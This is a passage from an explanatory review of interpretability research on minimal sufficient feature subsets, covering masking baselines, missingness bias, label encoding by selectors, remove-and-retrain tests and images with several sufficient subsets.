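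A sentence that contrasts good and bad points contains evidence for both labels. Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze (2020), in *Simplifying the explanation of deep neural networks with sufficient and necessary feature-sets*, object that Carter and colleagues mask every word outside the selected set, including those that oppose the prediction, since supporting words will naturally suffice if no opposing words remain. They propose leaving all the opposing words in place and masking only the supporting words that were not selected.

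Requiring a word to stay can make the subset larger. In the earlier text "The plot: slow, fun, superb", SIS returns "superb" alone. If "slow" has to stay, the subset needs "fun" as well as "superb" to reach the threshold of 0.9.

If a classifier labels "The acting is wonderful but the script is dreadful" negative, the word "dreadful" is probably enough to produce that label when the other words are masked. If "wonderful" has to stay, the subset may also need "but", which gives the second clause more weight. Word order also matters, because the same words can form "The acting is dreadful but the script is wonderful", and a model that ignores order must give both sentences the same label. Sentences like these may account for some of the 16% of SST-2 labels that changed when Pham and colleagues shuffled the words.

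### Sarcasm, neutral reviews and separate aspects

In "Great, two hours I'll never get back", the only obvious opinion word is positive, but the review is negative. The negative verdict comes from the phrase "I'll never get back", and none of its words is negative on a typical sentiment list. The text of a sarcastic review may not reveal the verdict at all, as when someone writes only "What a masterpiece" and gives the film one star. A classifier that labels this review positive may still have a one-word sufficient subset, "masterpiece", because a masking test counts a subset as sufficient if it preserves the model's answer, even when that answer is wrong.

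The main experiments also leave out neutral reviews. Carter and colleagues did not search reviews with predicted scores between 0.45 and 0.85, and SST-2 has only positive and negative labels. The finding that small subsets are enough therefore applies to reviews with a clear verdict.

On SNLI, which has a neutral label, people's accuracy on reduced texts fell by 49 percentage points for entailment but by less than 3 for neutral. A single word gives little reason to conclude that one sentence follows from or contradicts another, so "neutral" is a natural answer when information is missing. A sentiment classifier with a neutral label could likewise label a review neutral when most of its words are masked, even if the masked words expressed strong opinions.

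When a review covers several aspects, the words needed depend on which aspect the model scores. For the same beer reviews, the median subset was 2.6% of the text for appearance and 2.4% for palate. "Beautiful" and "gorgeous" were each enough for a positive appearance score in many reviews, while "watery" and "thin" were enough for a negative palate score. In one review, Carter and colleagues found a separate subset for each of the three aspects, and each subset contained only words about its own aspect.

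The separation isn't always so clear. "Perfect" was a complete subset for a positive palate score 50 times, but the word might describe the palate in those reviews and the colour of the beer in others. With the context masked, the network can't distinguish the two uses, so "perfect" could be wrong as evidence for a good palate score in another review.

### How much text can a language model lose?

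Large language models can still classify a text after a good part of it is deleted. *FrugalPrompt* (Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues, 2025) ranks the tokens of a text by importance and deletes the lowest-ranked ones. In the paper's example, "The movie was good, and I liked it very much" becomes "movie good liked much". The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3 70B on a text classification task with four deletion methods. Its accuracy with the full text was 95.3%.

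| Method | 80% of tokens kept | 60% kept | 50% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 94.8% | 94.3% | 93.8% |
| DecompX | 94.9% | 89.1% | 83.9% |
| LLMLingua2 | 93.8% | 88.9% | 64.4% |
| SelectiveContext | 92.0% | 88.7% | 63.4% |

Deleting half the tokens lowered the model's score by only 1.5 percentage points with the best method but by almost 32 with the worst. The smaller Llama-3 8B showed the same pattern, falling from 94.9% to 92.1% with GlobEnc and to 63.8% with SelectiveContext. A test that ranks tokens poorly would therefore greatly overstate how much text the model needs.

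GlobEnc and DecompX rank words using a separate BERT model with 110 million parameters, a tiny fraction of Llama's size. The words they rank highly are also useful to Llama, which suggests that these words carry evidence many models can use. In the beer-review result, by contrast, one network's subsets usually failed on another, but those subsets contained only a few per cent of the text.

These figures are averages over a dataset, so they don't show how many labels changed. A fall of 1.5 percentage points means that at least 1.5% of the texts went from right to wrong, but more could have done so if others went from wrong to right. Classification tolerates deletion unusually well compared with mathematical problems, where Llama-3 8B's success rate fell from 78.6% to 14.6% with only half the tokens, selected using GlobEnc.

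Raiyan and colleagues derive a limit on the harm from deleting a set *D* of *q* tokens:

increase in loss ≤ *C* Σ *s*ᵢ + (*γ*/2) *q*(*q* − 1),

where the sum runs over the deleted tokens, *s*ᵢ is the importance of token *i*, and *C* is a constant for the task. The constant *γ* limits how much the harm from deleting two tokens together can exceed the harm from deleting each separately. The first term is small if the deleted tokens are unimportant, but the second grows with the square of their number.

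They expect redundant tokens to pose little danger, because deleting both may do less harm than the sum of the two separate losses. In reviews, deleting both can do more harm than that sum. If either of two phrases is enough for a positive label, deleting one does almost no harm, but deleting both removes all the evidence. *γ* must be large enough to cover such pairs. With 100 deleted tokens, the second term is 4,950 times *γ*, so the limit gives little information about long reviews unless *γ* is tiny.

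Prompts can contain even more unnecessary text than reviews. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened prompts that teach a task through examples, while requiring the content of the model's output to stay the same. On average, 65.3% of the characters could be removed. The average was 85.8% for Llama-3.3-70B and 51.7% for Llama-3.1-8B, but only 44.1% for Mistral-Small, which has 24 billion parameters, so size isn't the only factor. Much of such a prompt is instructions and formatting, which a review doesn't have.

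The effect of deleting particular words is harder to predict. *J-Miner* (2026) extracts compact rules from language models trained as classifiers and uses the rules to find influential words. Deleting these words from texts given to a sentiment classifier based on Qwen3.5-0.8B moved its output in the direction the rules predicted 55.6% of the time, compared with 46.8% for random deletions of matched size. The rules clearly help, but in the other 44.4% of cases the output moved the wrong way or didn't move.

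### The words that a language model names

One can also ask a language model which words decided its answer. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) did this in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* with two versions of Tulu-2, an older model based on Llama 2. The models labelled tweets from the Sentiment140 dataset and named the single most important word in each. The researchers then replaced that word with "[REDACTED]" and asked for the label again. The label changed for only 12.0% of tweets with the 7-billion-parameter version and 14.0% with the 13-billion version.

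These low rates don't necessarily mean that the models named the wrong words. Doi and colleagues also redacted each word in turn to find the one that lowered the label's probability most. Redacting that word changed the label for 34.2% of 1,000 tweets with the smaller model and 30.4% with the larger. Because there are only two labels, if redacting any single word changes the label, redacting this one does. So for about two thirds of the tweets, no single word was necessary, and even a perfect explanation would have failed the test. Redacting the words that the models named changed the label between a third and a half as often as redacting the best possible word.

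Training the models on the words found by this search raised their success rates from 12.0% to 30.0% and from 14.0% to 25.5%. Without this training, the models reached 21.6% and 23.4% when they could name any number of words. All these rates measure whether the named words are necessary for the label. A tweet that contains "love" twice may keep its label when either one is redacted, even if "love" alone would be enough to produce that label.

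Researchers disagree about how much such tests reveal. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests don't suit language models' explanations of themselves, partly because asking for an explanation can change the answer. It also argues that a model generates its explanation like any other text, without access to information about how it reached the answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) instead tests whether a model's explanations help other models predict its answers. The explanations raised prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and, for the best models, corrected about a third of the errors. An explanation can help predict a model's answer without naming a set of words that would be enough to produce it.

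*Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tests sufficiency directly, though on a different task. Claude, GPT and Gemini models chose one of 13 financial advisers for each of 100 invented clients, then named the three most influential of 18 facts about the client. The researchers kept one fact at a time, replaced the other 17 with "[UNKNOWN]", and recorded how often the model chose the same adviser. In 58.1% of responses, at least one fact the model had not named preserved the choice more often than the weakest of the three it had named.

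For GPT-5.4, this happened in 76% of responses without reasoning, but only 40% at the highest reasoning setting. The test keeps only one fact at a time, so it can't show whether three named facts are sufficient together when none is sufficient alone. Similarly, a review may need both "not" and "bad" to keep a mildly positive label.

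## Does masking the rest show what the network used on the full input?

Most of the evidence so far comes from images that are almost entirely blank and texts that have lost most of their words. When a ResNet18 labels 51 scattered pixels on a flat background "ship", it may still have relied on something else in the original photograph. One main reason for doubt is the concern, raised at the start, that such images are unlike anything in training. The other is that the search chose the pixels to preserve a particular answer, so the choice itself may convey the label, whatever the pixels show.

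### Black squares and crossword puzzles

A convolutional network has to process a black square as part of the image, so the square can count as evidence for some class. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured this effect on 10,000 ImageNet photographs by blacking out patches of 16 by 16 pixels. With half of each image blacked out, ResNet50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". A grid of black squares looks a little like a crossword, so the network was apparently responding to the pattern of the squares.

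Once a quarter of a photograph was missing, ResNet50's predictions were mostly unrelated to the original class, as measured by distance in WordNet, a database of word meanings. Removing the least important patches first also changed the predictions quickly. The network misclassified a photograph of a flatworm whether the missing patches were the most important, the least important or chosen at random.

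This "missingness bias" can make a sufficient subset too large or too small. For the flatworm, a search has to keep enough of the animal to outweigh the blank squares, which favour "crossword puzzle", so it may keep more than it would otherwise need. For a photograph of a crossword, the blank squares already support the prediction, so a handful of pixels might pass the test.

### How the baseline value changes the subset

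The colour used to mask pixels can also determine which pixels the search returns. Suppose a network takes two neighbouring pixels as input, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and detects an edge if the right one is brighter than the left by more than 0.5. The left pixel is black and the right one is white, so the difference is 1. The table shows the difference when one of the two pixels is masked.

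| Value of masked pixels | Only the left pixel kept | Only the right pixel kept | Minimal sufficient subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0 | 1 | right |
| White (1) | 1 | 0 | left |
| Grey (0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | both |

The network and the image are the same in every row, but the three baselines give three different subsets. The left pixel is black, so masking it with a black baseline doesn't change it, and the search discards it as unnecessary. The search could discard the black parts of a penguin for the same reason.

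Real networks are similarly sensitive to the colour used for masking. Jain and colleagues ran LIME, which scores regions by masking groups of them, with eight masking colours and compared the top-ranked regions for every pair of colours. For ResNet50, the lists agreed barely more than random lists would. They then blacked out the top regions from four lists: ResNet50's own, one from a second ResNet50, one from a vision transformer and a random one. ResNet50's predictions changed about as often whichever list was used, so the black patches seem to have mattered more than what they covered.

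LIME's rankings are not sufficient subsets, and a subset that passes the test with a black baseline is sufficient for that baseline. But the result undermines the inference that, because these pixels are enough on black, they are the ones that matter.

### Making masked images less unfamiliar

The blank area alone is unlikely to determine the answer, because the subsets that ReX finds often fall on the object, as most did in the seashell photograph described earlier. If the blank area were enough, the selected pixels would have no particular reason to fall on the object. But the shell could be sufficient against a black background even if the network relied on the sand around it in the original photograph. This argument also doesn't cover the gradient-based search, which often selected pixels from the image's own background.

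A more direct solution is to use a vision transformer, which lets a researcher delete a patch instead of painting over it. This works because each patch token includes its position and the network can process any number of tokens. When Jain and colleagues deleted tokens from the input to ViT-S, a transformer slightly smaller than ResNet50, it often kept its original prediction with large parts of the image missing. When the prediction did change, the new class was usually related to the old one, and predictions didn't drift towards mazes and crosswords. For the flatworm, it predicted either "flatworm" or "sea slug". Deleting patches also removed the need for a baseline colour, so LIME's results no longer depended on one.

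A set of 20 tokens is still unlike the full 196 that such a transformer receives in training, but it contains no filler values. The method's main limitation is that it removes only whole patches. Carter's subsets consist of scattered pixels, which may leave few patches completely empty, so testing them on a transformer still requires a baseline value for the missing pixels. The supplement to *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* includes such a test on a vision transformer with 83.9% accuracy on ImageNet. The examples shown are again scattered pixels that mean little to a person.

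Another solution is to include masked images in training. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet50 with half the patches blacked out at random. Masking then changed its predictions much less, and masking the patches on its own LIME list changed them faster than masking those on the other three lists. The same training made little difference to the transformer, which suggests that deleting tokens had already avoided most of the problem.

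*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* tests a milder version, input dropout, which sets each pixel to zero with 20% probability in both training and testing. ResNet18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.2% to 94.2%, but its accuracy on artificially corrupted photographs rose from 75.1% to 80.4%. The sufficient subsets also became larger, which suggests that some of the tiny subsets had depended on the network's odd behaviour on images unlike those it was trained on. If unfamiliar masking had only made images harder to classify, training with masked pixels should have made the subsets smaller. Similarly, Feng and colleagues found that training on shortened questions roughly doubled the number of words a model needed. However, training with 20% of the pixels removed does little to prepare a network for images with 95% removed.

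Training a new network on masked images can also reveal evidence about the class that the original network couldn't use. Inception v3 correctly classified fewer than 1% of ImageNet photographs when given only a random 10% of their pixels. According to the supplement, a new Inception v3 trained on such images reached 64.5%.

But retraining produces a different network, whose sufficient subsets may differ from the original's. If the masks depend on the label, the new network may also learn to predict the label from which pixels are masked.

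### When the choice of features gives away the label

*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) describes a selector that keeps one pixel from each photograph of a cat or a dog, taking it from the left half for one animal and the right half for the other. Anyone who knows the scheme can name the animal from the pixel's position, even if the pixel shows only carpet. The selector has itself classified the photograph and conveyed the answer through its choice of pixel, which is called encoding.

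Selectors can learn such codes without anyone intending it. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained L2X, which learns to pick a fixed number of features, to keep a single pixel from each handwritten digit. Its predictor named the digit correctly 96.0% of the time. They also proved that if the image determines the label and there are at least as many pixels as classes, a selector and predictor trained together with a penalty for each selected pixel do best by keeping at most one. The position of that pixel tells the predictor the class.

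To detect encoding, Jethani and colleagues propose a test called EVAL-X. It trains a separate network on images in which each pixel is kept or masked at random with equal probability, so this network can't learn to associate particular positions with particular labels. The test then gives this network the selected pixels. The table shows the results for ten digits. REAL-X, the researchers' own method, trains its predictor on random masks in the same way. A network that received full images scored 97.8%.

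| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X (one pixel) | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

The figure for L2X is close to guessing, though unfamiliar masking may have lowered it. A random mask keeps about 392 of the 784 pixels, so the EVAL-X network had almost certainly never trained on an image with only one pixel visible. The drop is still far too large if one pixel's brightness identifies a digit. On the two-class task of recognising an enlarged heart in chest X-rays, L2X fell from 75.0% to 54.0%. Two radiologists ranked the selections of four methods, giving REAL-X an average rank of 1.08 and L2X 3.57.

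Puli and colleagues give a general definition. Let *S* be the selected features and *a* their values. A selection method encodes if, for some selections that occur with positive probability,

*P*(*y* | *x*_S = *a*, and the method selected *S*) ≠ *P*(*y* | *x*_S = *a*).

A method encodes when its choice of features gives information about the label beyond what the values of those features give. A method that chooses the same features for every input can't encode, because a choice that never varies carries no information about the label.

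Their main example has three features, *a*, *b* and *c*, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. If *c* is 1, the label equals *a* with 90% probability, and if *c* is 0, it equals *b* with the same probability. Suppose a selector shows *a* when *c* is 1 and *b* when *c* is 0. The value it shows matches the label 90% of the time. But the value of *a* alone matches the label only 70% of the time, because half the time the label depends on *b*. The other 20 percentage points come from the selector's hidden use of *c*.

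The same thing can happen in reviews such as "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great" and "My day was terrible, but the movie was good". A selector could read the end of each sentence and show the word "terrible" only for the first. The word would then predict a negative label perfectly in these two reviews, although it describes the reviewer's day. Puli and colleagues use such cases to show that encoding doesn't require a code based on position alone; the selected word can look like reasonable evidence.

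This makes encoding hard to detect. In the example with three features, the EVAL-X network would predict that the label equals the value it is shown and would be right 90% of the time, since the selector shows *a* only when *a* governs the label. Puli and colleagues prove that the selection with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes, but that a selection that encodes can score higher than one that doesn't when both are limited to a few features. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* demonstrates the problem on film reviews. Its method looks up the label that a model has already predicted, then selects ten tokens based on how strongly they are associated with it. These tokens scored 83.7% under EVAL-X, which didn't flag them as encoding.

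Puli and colleagues propose a stricter score, STRIPE-X, that accounts for how much information the choice of features adds to their values. They applied it to a large language model's explanations of film-review sentiment and report that the explanations encoded the label even when the prompt included an instruction to avoid this.

Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, instead try to prevent encoding during training. A predictor can learn to read a zero as a signal because zeros mark the masked features. Their method, Hide&Seek, replaces the zero with a value drawn at random from the data. It also masks by degrees, so that the predictor receives

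*z*ⱼ = *m*ⱼ*x*ⱼ + (1 − *m*ⱼ)*r*ⱼ,

where *x*ⱼ is the original value of feature *j*, *r*ⱼ is the random value and *m*ⱼ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the original that remains.

In one example, a café's profit depends on sales of hot chocolate on cold days and of iced drinks on warm ones. If a selector replaces the temperature with a zero on every warm day, the predictor can use the zero to identify warm days, even though the masking makes temperature seem irrelevant on those days. In artificial data of this kind, where the deciding feature is equally likely to fall on either side of its threshold, a selector can hide that feature half the time without reducing accuracy. INVASE identified the feature as important in about 51% of instances and L2X in about 58%, close to the theoretical prediction of 50% for a system that encodes information this way. Hide&Seek identified it in 100% of instances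 in a typical run.

The safeguard is incomplete because Hide&Seek draws each replacement value independently. It might combine a hot day with record sales of hot chocolate, and a predictor could learn that such combinations indicate masking. Ellinson and colleagues found no sign of this in artificial data, even when the correlation between features was 0.9. Masking may be easier to detect in photographs, where a random pixel in the middle of a blue sky stands out. Their only test on images used handwritten 3s and 8s, and nobody knows which pixels are the correct subset for those.

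### New networks trained on 5% of the pixels

In the CIFAR-10 experiments described earlier, encoding couldn't have helped the original networks because they had trained on full images and had no opportunity to learn a code. The main worry about their 92 to 95% accuracy on 51 pixels is that the masked images were unlike those they had trained on. To address this, *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* also trained new networks from scratch on the selected pixels, with all others set to zero, and tested them on the selected pixels of new images. A new ResNet20 reached 92.49%, almost the same as the 92.52% that design achieves on full images. With a random 5% of the pixels, it reached 50.25%.

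The researchers conclude that the subsets contain real statistical patterns in the photographs, which generalise from training images to test images, and that the original results were not just an effect of overconfidence. But a first network had chosen the pixels in every image, including the test images, to preserve its own prediction. The researchers used the predicted class to avoid revealing the true one when the first network was wrong. A new network could therefore score about 92.5% just by inferring the first network's prediction from the choice of pixels.

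The positions of 51 pixels chosen from 1,024 can encode about 289 bits, which is more than enough to identify a class. The search can encode the class this way by accident, without being trained to do so. Suppose every pixel in an image has a brightness of 1, and a classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight for each class and adds up the results. Backward selection would keep the 51 pixels whose weights most favour the chosen class, such as "ship" or "frog". The selected pixels would all look the same, but their positions would reveal which class the search was run for.

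The supplement reports the accuracy of new networks on pixels that a network of a different design had selected, and the result makes this explanation more plausible.

| Pixels selected by | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 (92.52% on full images) | 92.49% | 92.53% | 92.47% |
| ResNet18 (95.17%) | 94.88% | 94.96% | 94.88% |
| VGG16 (93.69%) | 92.05% | 92.57% | 92.60% |
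| Random choice | 50.25% | 51.27% | 53.66% |

Accuracy depends mostly on which network selected the pixels and hardly at all on which one was trained on them. A new ResNet20 trained on ResNet18's selections scored 94.88%, more than two percentage points above what ResNet20 achieves on complete photographs. On the corrupted photographs, it scored 75.1%, the same as ResNet18 on full images and well above the 69.4% that ResNet20 scores on them. A small network is unlikely to do better with a twentieth of the pixels unless selecting them already did some of the classifying, though the supplement presents the table as evidence that the subsets are valid for any design.

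The table doesn't show whether the new networks got the first network's answer from the pixels' positions or their colours. The most direct control would be to train a network on the masks alone, with a 1 for each selected pixel and a 0 for every other pixel. An accuracy near 92% would mean that the positions are enough to explain the result, while an accuracy near 10% would mean that the colours are essential.

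Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, ran this control on CIFAR-10 with different masks, which marked the pixels that gradient-based methods rank as most important. A ResNet-18 that received only the masks reached almost 80% accuracy at best, compared with 85% for full images. So a classifier can get most of what it needs on this dataset from pixel positions. Neither the overinterpretation paper nor its supplement reports the same test for the 51-pixel subsets, and masks from backward selection might contain more or less information about the class.

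If the masks alone gave an intermediate result, a second control would help. The researchers had already trained networks on random 5% subsets of pixels, whose positions carry no information about the label. Testing these networks on the selected pixels would show how much the colours contribute when a network has not learned to infer the label from pixel positions. However, colours chosen to suit an answer can mislead these networks too, as with the ten tokens from film reviews.

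The supplement also reports how the new networks performed on complete photographs, but the results are inconclusive. Without random crops and flips in training, ResNet20 scored 21.0% after training on selected pixels and 38.7% after training on random ones. This would be expected if the first network had learned to rely on the positions of the selected pixels, which a complete photograph doesn't show. But VGG16 showed the opposite pattern, scoring 41.6% after training on selected pixels and 25.7% after training on random ones. The networks were also trained only on sparse photographs, so their scores may partly reflect how unfamiliar complete ones were.

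The ImageNet results better support the claim that a few pixels contain real evidence. With 10% of the pixels, a new Inception v3 scored 71.4% on the selected ones and 64.5% on random ones. Encoding can't explain the 64.5%, since random positions don't depend on the class. When the true label only had to be among the network's top five answers, random pixels scored higher than selected ones, 85.4% to 83.7%. A likely reason is that the search preserved only the first network's top answer, so it may have discarded the evidence for the true class when that answer was wrong.

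### Removing the important pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, used retraining in the opposite direction. Their test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), deletes the pixels that a method ranks as most important from every training and test image, then trains a new network on what is left. A large fall in accuracy suggests that the method had found the important pixels. Without retraining, accuracy might fall only because the damaged images look unfamiliar to the network. An earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating Feature Importance Estimates* (2018), reports that a retrained network still reached 63.5% accuracy on ImageNet with 90% of the pixels removed, compared with 76.7% on complete images.

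By this measure, many popular ranking methods did no better than a random ranking. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which combine rankings from several noisy copies of an image, did better. But Jethani and colleagues and *Don't be fooled* (2023) both point out that ROAR has the same weakness as training on selected pixels, because the new network can learn from the locations of the missing pixels. This can make a good method appear to fail. If the method removes exactly the dog from each photograph, the dog-shaped gap still identifies the class, so accuracy stays high. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, encoding would instead make the selected pixels appear more informative than they are.

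Rong and colleagues found that the way removed pixels are filled in affects how methods for scoring pixel importance rank against each other. They compared eight such methods in two tests, one removing the most important pixels first and the other removing the least important first. When they replaced the removed pixels with a fixed value, the two tests produced unrelated rankings of the methods, with a correlation of −0.01. When they instead used a weighted average of the neighbouring pixels plus a little noise, which makes the gaps much harder to detect, the correlation rose to 0.61.

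The more natural filling also made retraining largely unnecessary. Testing the original network gave nearly the same rankings as retraining, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders of removal, and took less than 1% of the computing time. This version, called ROAD, reduces both problems and still tests the network that researchers want to understand. However, it relies on neighbouring pixels being similar, so it works only for images, as *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) notes. In a sentence, a missing "not" can't be filled in by averaging the words on either side. With only 5% of an image's pixels left, the filling would also turn them into a blurred version of the whole photograph, which is a different input from 51 separate pixels on a blank background.

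## If several subsets suffice, which one does the network rely on?

Even a masking test that works as intended may not show which subset the network relies on, because several subsets of the same input may pass it. Camburu treats each minimal sufficient subset as a separate potential explanation of a prediction, and says that a complete account would ideally list them all.

An input can have an extremely large number of minimal sufficient subsets. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, point out that no minimal subset can contain another, which limits an input of *n* features to C(*n*, ⌊*n*/2⌋) of them, the number of ways to choose half the features, rounded down. Suppose a classifier answers "yes" if at least 24 of an image's 49 patches are green. An entirely green image reaches the limit, because any 24 patches are a minimal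 sufficient subset, and there are about 63 trillion ways to choose them. Chockler and colleagues also prove that knowing one subset doesn't make finding another any easier.

### Photographs with more than one sufficient subset

*One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020) provides an early count for real photographs. The researchers divided each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images into a grid of 49 patches and looked for minimal groups of patches on which VGG, an older convolutional network, kept at least 90% of its confidence on the full image. Their search started with the patches that a heatmap ranked highest, then added one patch at a time, keeping only the most promising combinations. About 80% of the images had a sufficient group of ten patches (about a fifth of the image) or fewer.

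The widest search found two or more groups with no patch in common for 18% of the images. When two groups could share one patch, 31% of the images had between two and five. The paper also gives an average of about two non-overlapping groups per image, which doesn't fit its result that 79% of the images had exactly one. When Chockler and colleagues ran the same program on a VGG network, 17% of the images had more than one non-overlapping group, so the 18% figure is probably right.

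Chockler and colleagues' own tool, MultEX, starts from the map of important pixels that ReX produces. It places a circular window on the image at random and masks everything outside. If the network doesn't return the original class, MultEX enlarges the window, and if that fails, it moves the window towards more important pixels. Once the window contains enough for the network to return the original class, MultEX rebuilds the subset from the pixels inside, adding the highest-ranked first, until the network returns that class again. The table shows how many of about 3,900 ImageNet photographs had at least two non-overlapping sufficient subsets, under two definitions of sufficiency.

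| Network | Same top class | Same top class and at least 90% of the original confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 92% | 48% |
| ConvNeXt Large | 98% | 13% |
| ViT-B/32 | 31% | 5% |

For ConvNeXt, nearly every photograph has several parts that can each put the right class first, but few have several that can each restore at least 90% of the original confidence. Shitole and colleagues' program found more than one part that met the 90% requirement in 28% of the photographs, about twice as many as MultEX did. These figures are lower limits, because a search can miss some parts.

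Additional subsets can reveal mistakes that a single one would hide. ResNet50 labelled a photograph of a tennis player "racket", and MultEX found three sufficient subsets. Two included part of the racket, while the third showed part of the player's shorts. The network's confidence was slightly higher on the third (0.25 versus about 0.23). A developer who saw only one of the first two would have no reason to suspect a problem.

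Seeing several subsets also helps people predict what a network will do. Shitole and colleagues display them in a diagram called a structured attention graph. Each sufficient subset appears at the top, and below it are the subsets that remain after removing one patch, with the network's confidence on each. Sixty students predicted which of two partly hidden photographs would get the higher confidence. Students given the graphs answered an average of 8.6 out of 10 questions correctly, while the groups given two different kinds of heatmap averaged 5.4 and 5.3, barely better than guessing.

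### Combining many parts or needing any one of several

A network can have many sufficient subsets for different reasons. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (Jiang, Khorram and Li, 2022) calls a network "compositional" if it builds up confidence from many parts, so that losing one part lowers confidence only a little. It calls a network "disjunctive" if any of several small groups of patches is enough for high confidence, as in a logical OR. Removing a patch from one of those groups then lowers confidence sharply.

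To measure the difference, they searched 5,000 ImageNet photographs for minimal groups of patches that kept 90% of the original confidence, replacing the other patches with a blurred version of the image. They then removed patches from each group one at a time and counted the reduced groups that still kept a given share of the confidence. A compositional network should have many of these reduced groups. The groups could overlap, so there are more of them than in the earlier counts.

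| Network | Groups per image | Patches per group | Reduced groups that keep 80% | Reduced groups that keep 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 6.9 | 7.2 | 27 | 330 |
| ResNet50, older training | 6.8 | 7.3 | 54 | 297 |
| ResNet50, newer training | 9.5 | 6.4 | 194 | 592 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.3 | 6.1 | 980 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T (transformer) | 8.9 | 8.0 | 222 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S (transformer) | 9.0 | 7.7 | 72 | 2,408 |
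| DeiT-S, distilled | 10.2 | 5.8 | 58 | 468 |

Judging by the last column, ConvNeXt and the ordinary transformers are far more compositional than the older convolutional networks. The distilled DeiT-S, which learned partly by imitating a convolutional network, has about a fifth of the ordinary version's count. Group size explains some of the differences, since a group of eight patches contains 254 smaller groups and a group of six contains only 62. But it can't explain ConvNeXt-T, which has a very high count even though its groups are small.

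Normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers inside a network, had the largest effect, although Jiang and colleagues had expected the use of attention or convolution to matter most. Layer normalisation rescales the feature maps together, while batch normalisation rescales each one separately. When slightly modified versions of ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T were switched from layer to batch normalisation, about 78% fewer reduced groups kept half the confidence, while accuracy fell by only half a percentage point. The researchers suggest that batch normalisation lets a few strong features dominate the prediction. Two networks with nearly the same design and accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how they combine evidence.

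Kelly and colleagues object that the definition of sufficiency behind these counts requires a group of patches to keep a share of the original confidence, but doesn't require the original class to rank first. If a network's confidence on the full photograph is 0.3 and the threshold is 90%, a group passes at 0.27 even if another class has a probability of 0.5. With a low enough threshold, any combination of patches would pass. When Chockler and colleagues tested this on ResNet50, the original class ranked first for 94% of the groups that the program returned at a threshold of 90%, but for only 2% at a threshold near zero.

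The objection therefore matters less for the groups themselves, which had to meet the 90% threshold, than for the reduced groups, some of which kept only half the confidence. If we count only the reduced groups that kept 80%, ConvNeXt-T still has 18 times as many as the older ResNet50. But DeiT-S has fewer than the newer ResNet50, so the contrast between transformers and convolutional networks is much less clear.

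The counts also depend on what replaces the missing patches. When Jiang and colleagues used zeros instead of a blurred image, the number of reduced groups that kept half the confidence fell from 5,360 to 769 for ConvNeXt-T and from 297 to 234 for ResNet50. This cut the ratio between the two networks' counts from 18 to about 3. A blurred image still shows the broad layout of the photograph, and some networks may use that layout better than others.

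### More subsets, higher accuracy

Networks tend to be more accurate when several separate parts of a photograph support the same answer. *How many views does your deep neural network use for prediction?* (Kawano, Kutsuna and Sano, 2024) counts "minimal sufficient views", non-overlapping subsets of an image that each preserve the top class. The method divides the image into 16 regions and masks the one whose removal changes the network's output least. It divides what remains into 16 again and continues until the next removal would change the class. Like SIS, it then masks the subset that is left and searches the rest of the image for another.

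In one photograph of a cat, any one of six subsets of the pixels was enough for ResNet-101 to give the label "Egyptian cat". The subsets showed features such as an eye with facial stripes, an ear and the stripes on the body. When all six were masked, the network labeled the photograph as a kind of butterfly.

ResNet-101 correctly classified 53.8% of the ImageNet validation images that had one sufficient subset, 80.8% of those with two, 86.5% of those with three and 93.7% of those with ten or more. This is probably partly because some photographs are easier than others. Among images that the network labelled "pizza", those with more than five subsets included typical pizzas with tomato sauce and toppings, while those with only one included plain pizzas and some objects that weren't pizzas.

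But the pattern also holds between networks, and easy photographs can't explain that, because Kawano and colleagues tested many networks on the same 1,000 images. Networks with more sufficient subsets per image were usually more accurate. The rank correlation was 0.93, higher than the correlation between average confidence and accuracy. The researchers suggest that support from several parts of the image is one reason for high accuracy. Alternatively, more accurate networks may classify masked images better, so that more subsets pass the test. Either explanation fits Kelly and colleagues' finding that more accurate networks tended to have smaller sufficient subsets, which leaves room for more of them in each photograph.

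### When either subset would do

Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined if each of two or more causes would have been enough by itself. A common test for a cause is whether the outcome would have been different without it. If either of two subsets is enough for the network's prediction, removing one usually doesn't change the prediction, because the other remains. Neither subset is then necessary, although removing both would change the prediction.

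Camburu and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that scores the taste of a beer. In "Tastes good, refreshing", the words "good" and "refreshing" are each worth 0.6, and the model takes the stronger of the two rather than adding them. The two minimal sufficient subsets are {"Tastes", "good"} and {"Tastes", "refreshing"}. SIS would return only one of them, because its subsets can't share the word "Tastes".

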